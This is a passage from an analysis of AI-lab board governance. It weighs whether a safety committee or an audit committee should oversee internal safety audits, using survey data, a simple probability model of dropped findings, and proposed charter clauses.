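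### The self-review objection

The main objection to giving safety audits to a safety committee is that the committee would oversee audits of its own decisions. In the example, its members approved a release based on tests that the lab had not fully monitored. If the auditors rate the finding serious, those members will look careless.

This could matter even if they acted in good faith. They could believe that the missing records made no difference to the release, and so agree with the head of research that the finding is minor and give him the six months. When they approved next year's audit plan, they could choose a new subject instead of reviewing release decisions again. Each choice would seem reasonable on its own.

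One reply is that the committee may itself have been wronged. Managers let it believe that the lab had monitored the tests, so its members have a strong reason to find out who knew otherwise. This is persuasive if the committee asked about monitoring and got a false answer, but much less so if it never asked, because a full account would then include its own failure to ask.

The audit committee would also sometimes have to review its own decisions. If it had approved a public statement that the lab monitors all its tests, the 48 runs would embarrass it too.

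The objection is more serious if the safety committee can stop a release, because it then shares responsibility for every release it allows. Boeing's safety committee makes recommendations, so an audit of a delivery decision would mostly be about management. A lab could weaken the objection by taking away its safety committee's power to stop releases, but then the committee that best understood the 48 runs could no longer stop the tests.

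Moving only the audits that create the conflict makes more sense. The safety committee could oversee audits of monitoring, security and testing, while the audit committee oversaw audits of what the safety committee knew and decided. The 48 runs would then produce one finding about the missing monitoring, which would go to the safety committee, and another about the evidence behind the release, which would go to the audit committee. The auditors would have to separate the two themselves, since either management or the safety committee might prefer to treat everything as a monitoring problem.

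### Whether audit committees have the time and skills

People who want to move safety audits away from the audit committee usually say that its agenda is full and its members have mainly financial skills. Survey evidence supports the point about skills better than the point about the full agenda.

The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2025), produced with Deloitte, draws on 237 responses from autumn 2024, mostly from board members of large US public companies. 88% agreed that their audit committee had enough time for its agenda. Companies set aside an average of 2 hours and 28 minutes for a quarterly meeting, 16 minutes less than the year before, which adds up to just under ten hours a year.

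But only 20% of respondents said that the audit committee had primary oversight of AI governance, while 58% said the full board did and 10% named a risk committee. A committee with enough time for accounts and cybersecurity might not have enough for a lab's safety audits as well, especially in the lab's first years as a listed company.

Audit committee chairs sounded more worried at six meetings that Tapestry Networks held between March and June 2025. One said that the audit committee seemed "totally inadequate" for such complex and potentially existential issues, given its other responsibilities. The speakers are anonymous and Tapestry Networks didn't count how many agreed, so we can't tell how many chairs feel overloaded. KPMG's *On the 2026 audit committee agenda* (2025) illustrates the workload with eight topics, ranging from tariffs and climate reporting to the finance department's use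 of technology. It also reports that many boards are reconsidering which committee has the time and expertise to oversee data governance and perhaps cybersecurity.

How a committee uses its time may matter as much as how much time it has. The Center for Audit Quality's *Voices from the Audit Committee* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 audit committee members. According to Morrison's *Directors Speak* (2026), a common complaint in these interviews was that presentations use up time the directors need for discussion. In such a presentation, the 48 runs could easily become one line on a slide about technology controls.

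The evidence on skills is clearer. In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, a survey of close to 250 audit committee members, 82% describe their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited, and 70% name technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needs. *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) covered the survey as new in September 2026. Outside accountants see the same problem. Asked what audit committees find most challenging, 57% of audit partners chose AI governance and 51% chose cybersecurity, according to Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026).

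One chair told Tapestry Networks, "I realized I was not qualified to judge AI," and added that nobody else on the audit committee was either. That board moved AI oversight to its technology committee, which included two chief information officers.

A safety committee doesn't automatically solve this problem, because its members come from the same board. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 71% of about 600 directors of US public companies said their whole board needed stronger AI skills to oversee the company effectively. A safety committee also doesn't always spend more time on its work. Transocean's met only once in 2010.

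None of these surveys covers AI labs specifically, and most of the companies in them probably use AI without developing advanced models. A lab's directors may know far more about AI than these respondents but could still know little about dangerous-capability tests or monitoring. The accounting firms behind much of this research also sell services to boards, so they benefit when directors feel unprepared.

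### Advisers, shared members and a safety expert

A board that wants to keep everything with the audit committee could try to make up for the missing skills, most quickly by hiring outside advisers. Someone who has run similar tests could explain in an hour why the 48 runs matter and what evidence would show that nothing went wrong. But the directors have to realize that they need the adviser, and those who understand least may be the most willing to accept that the runs were low risk. A standing contract that has the adviser read every safety finding before the committee meets would solve this problem. The committee should choose the adviser itself, because management could pick someone who tends to agree with management.

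Directors who sit on both committees can pass on information between meetings without needing a contract. But Wells Fargo's audit and risk committees shared members and still failed to connect the evidence each had received. In the example, a shared member would give the audit committee the knowledge it lacks, but would also have helped to approve the release, which would make the committee somewhat less independent of that decision.

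Letting the safety committee's chair attend as a guest would avoid part of this problem. Most companies would need to change little, since 82% of the Center for Audit Quality's respondents said non-members may attend audit committee meetings, and 81% said all directors can see the committee's papers. Where guests can attend, they are about as likely to be observers (49%) as active participants (46%). The chair could explain the technical risk of the 48 runs, answer questions about the release, and leave before the audit committee discussed what the safety committee had done.

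Adding a safety expert to the audit committee is the strongest of these remedies, because the expert would have a vote on the audit plan, the budget and the chief audit executive's job. But boards don't seem to recruit this way. Only 27% of directors in PwC's survey rated specialized expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in their next board candidate, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture. Of those who thought a colleague should be replaced, just 36% said their board considered skill gaps in succession planning.

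A lab probably values AI expertise more than the average company does, but it has fewer candidates to choose from. The listing rules' ban on consulting fees could also exclude people who already advise the lab on safety. If the committee has only one expert and the other members leave technical questions to that person, its understanding depends on one part-time director who may miss a meeting or be wrong.

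### How two committees can lose a finding

Sending a finding to two committees gives it a second chance of attention, but it also gives each committee a reason to assume the other is dealing with it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the second effect outweighs the first. It covers borderline findings, which are serious enough to need action but not so alarming that any director would insist on it. In this calculation, a committee takes up a finding if it demands a repair and follows it through to completion.

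| Arrangement | Chance that a committee takes up a finding it sees | Findings dropped out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One committee | 70% | 30 |
| Two committees see every finding and decide independently | 60% each | 16 |
| Two committees see every finding, but each relies on the other | 40% each | 36 |
| Each finding goes to only one of the two committees | 60% | 40 |

A single committee that takes up 70 of 100 findings drops 30. If two committees each take up 60%, the chance that both drop the same finding is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%. If each relies on the other and takes up only 40%, that chance rises to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%, which is worse than the single committee's 30% even though twice as many directors have seen the findings.

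If two committees each take up a share *p* of findings, together they drop (1 − *p*)² of them. They break even with a single committee when this equals 0.30, which makes *p* about 0.45. Each of the two can therefore be much less diligent than a single committee, and together they still lose fewer findings as long as each takes up more than about 45%.

This result depends on both committees seeing every finding. Under strict split reporting, each finding goes to one committee according to its subject, so the other committee can't catch what the first one misses. If each committee takes up 60% of what it receives, the lab loses 40 findings out of 100, the worst result in the table. A specialized safety committee might take up 80% of safety findings, but the result would then depend on someone sending each finding to the right committee.

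The 16% figure is also somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that the committees' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that 20 of the 100 findings are too badly written for either committee to understand. To reach 60 findings, each committee must take up 75% of the 80 clear ones. Five of the clear findings would then be missed by both committees (0.25 × 0.25 × 80), along with the 20 unclear ones, for a total of 25. A second committee helps little when a report is vague, which is a reason for the auditors to write "nobody monitored 48 tests" and not "monitoring coverage requires enhancement."

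Nobody has measured these rates at an AI lab, but relying on others to handle a problem is a risk. At Wells Fargo, an investigator warned a senior auditor about sales misconduct, and the auditor left the matter to the investigator.

### Charter clauses that close the gap

Few companies have had to write rules for this. Parker, Berlin and Brown note in *Oversight in the AI Era* that only 12% of S&P 500 companies have a board-level risk committee, and most of those are in financial services. A lab with both an audit and a safety committee could put the following clauses in the internal audit charter and repeat them in both committees' charters.

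| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Default owner | The safety committee follows up safety findings. The audit committee follows up findings about the safety committee's own decisions, and any finding that neither committee has claimed. |
| One shared log | The chief audit executive keeps a single log of findings, with the responsible manager, the committee in charge, the original deadline and the evidence of repair. Both committees review it at every regular meeting. Only internal audit may close an entry. |
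| Copies to both chairs | The chief audit executive sends every safety finding to both chairs when management receives it, and sends urgent findings within one working day. |
| Joint approval of the plan | Both committees approve the audit plan and its budget. Either may propose an audit, and neither may block an audit of its own work. |
| Consent to removal | The company may not dismiss, suspend or reassign the chief audit executive without the consent of both committees. |

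A default owner reduces the temptation to rely on the other committee. Suppose the owner takes up 70% of borderline findings and the other committee, knowing it isn't in charge, takes up 40% of them. The lab then drops 18% of borderline findings (0.3 × 0.6), half as many as when both committees take up 40%. For the 48 runs, the safety committee would know on the first day that the missing monitoring was its job, and the audit committee would know that it had to examine the evidence behind the release.

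The log is useful even if a lab has only one committee. If the committee takes up 70% of findings at one meeting and 70% of the rest at the next, it drops only 9%. The second rate is probably too optimistic, because the same directors have already passed over those findings once. If they take up only half of the rest, they drop 15%, still slightly less than the 16% for two independent committees. But the second meeting is three months later, which is too late for a test program that should stop immediately. The log also keeps the original deadline visible, which makes it harder for the head of research to extend a six-month deadline to a year.

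Sending copies to both chairs prevents findings from reaching only one committee and makes management's choice of label less important. The head of research could still argue that the 48 runs were a matter of engineering procedure, but both chairs would already have read what the auditors found. Auditors should still discuss a draft with the managers concerned to correct mistakes, as they normally do. If that discussion drags on, the chairs need to know about a serious finding before everyone has agreed on its wording.

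When both committees approve the audit plan, the safety committee has a say in which controls the auditors test. Parker and colleagues recommend that the yearly plan concentrate on AI models that the company's risk management program classifies as high risk. That is a sensible use of limited time, but at a lab, management's own ratings would then determine what the auditors examine. The head of research called the 48 runs low risk, so a plan based on those ratings might never have included them. The committees could reserve part of the plan to check a sample of activities that management considers low risk.

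The two committees need to approve the budget along with the plan, or the audit committee could agree to a monitoring audit and then decline to pay for the specialists. If they can't agree, the board's independent directors should decide by a fixed date. Without such a date, a disagreement could delay the whole plan, including work that both committees want. In a survey by the company Board Intelligence, 86% of directors blamed overly rigid or inconsistent processes for delayed, rushed or poor decisions in the previous six months, according to Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026).

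If both committees must consent to removing the chief audit executive, an angry executive has to convince two groups of directors. This also corrects a weakness of split reporting, because the committee that heard the finding can block the removal. The requirement should cover suspension and reassignment as well as dismissal, since Wells Fargo's chief auditor spent about a year on paid leave before he retired. It gives little protection if the same people sit on both committees, so most members of each should not sit on the other.

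The same rule makes it harder to remove an incompetent chief audit executive, and a safety committee that liked lenient audits could protect one. The independent directors could settle this kind of deadlock too, after hearing from the chief audit executive without management in the room. They should also check the log before deciding, to see whether an executive asked for the removal before fixing a problem the auditors had found.
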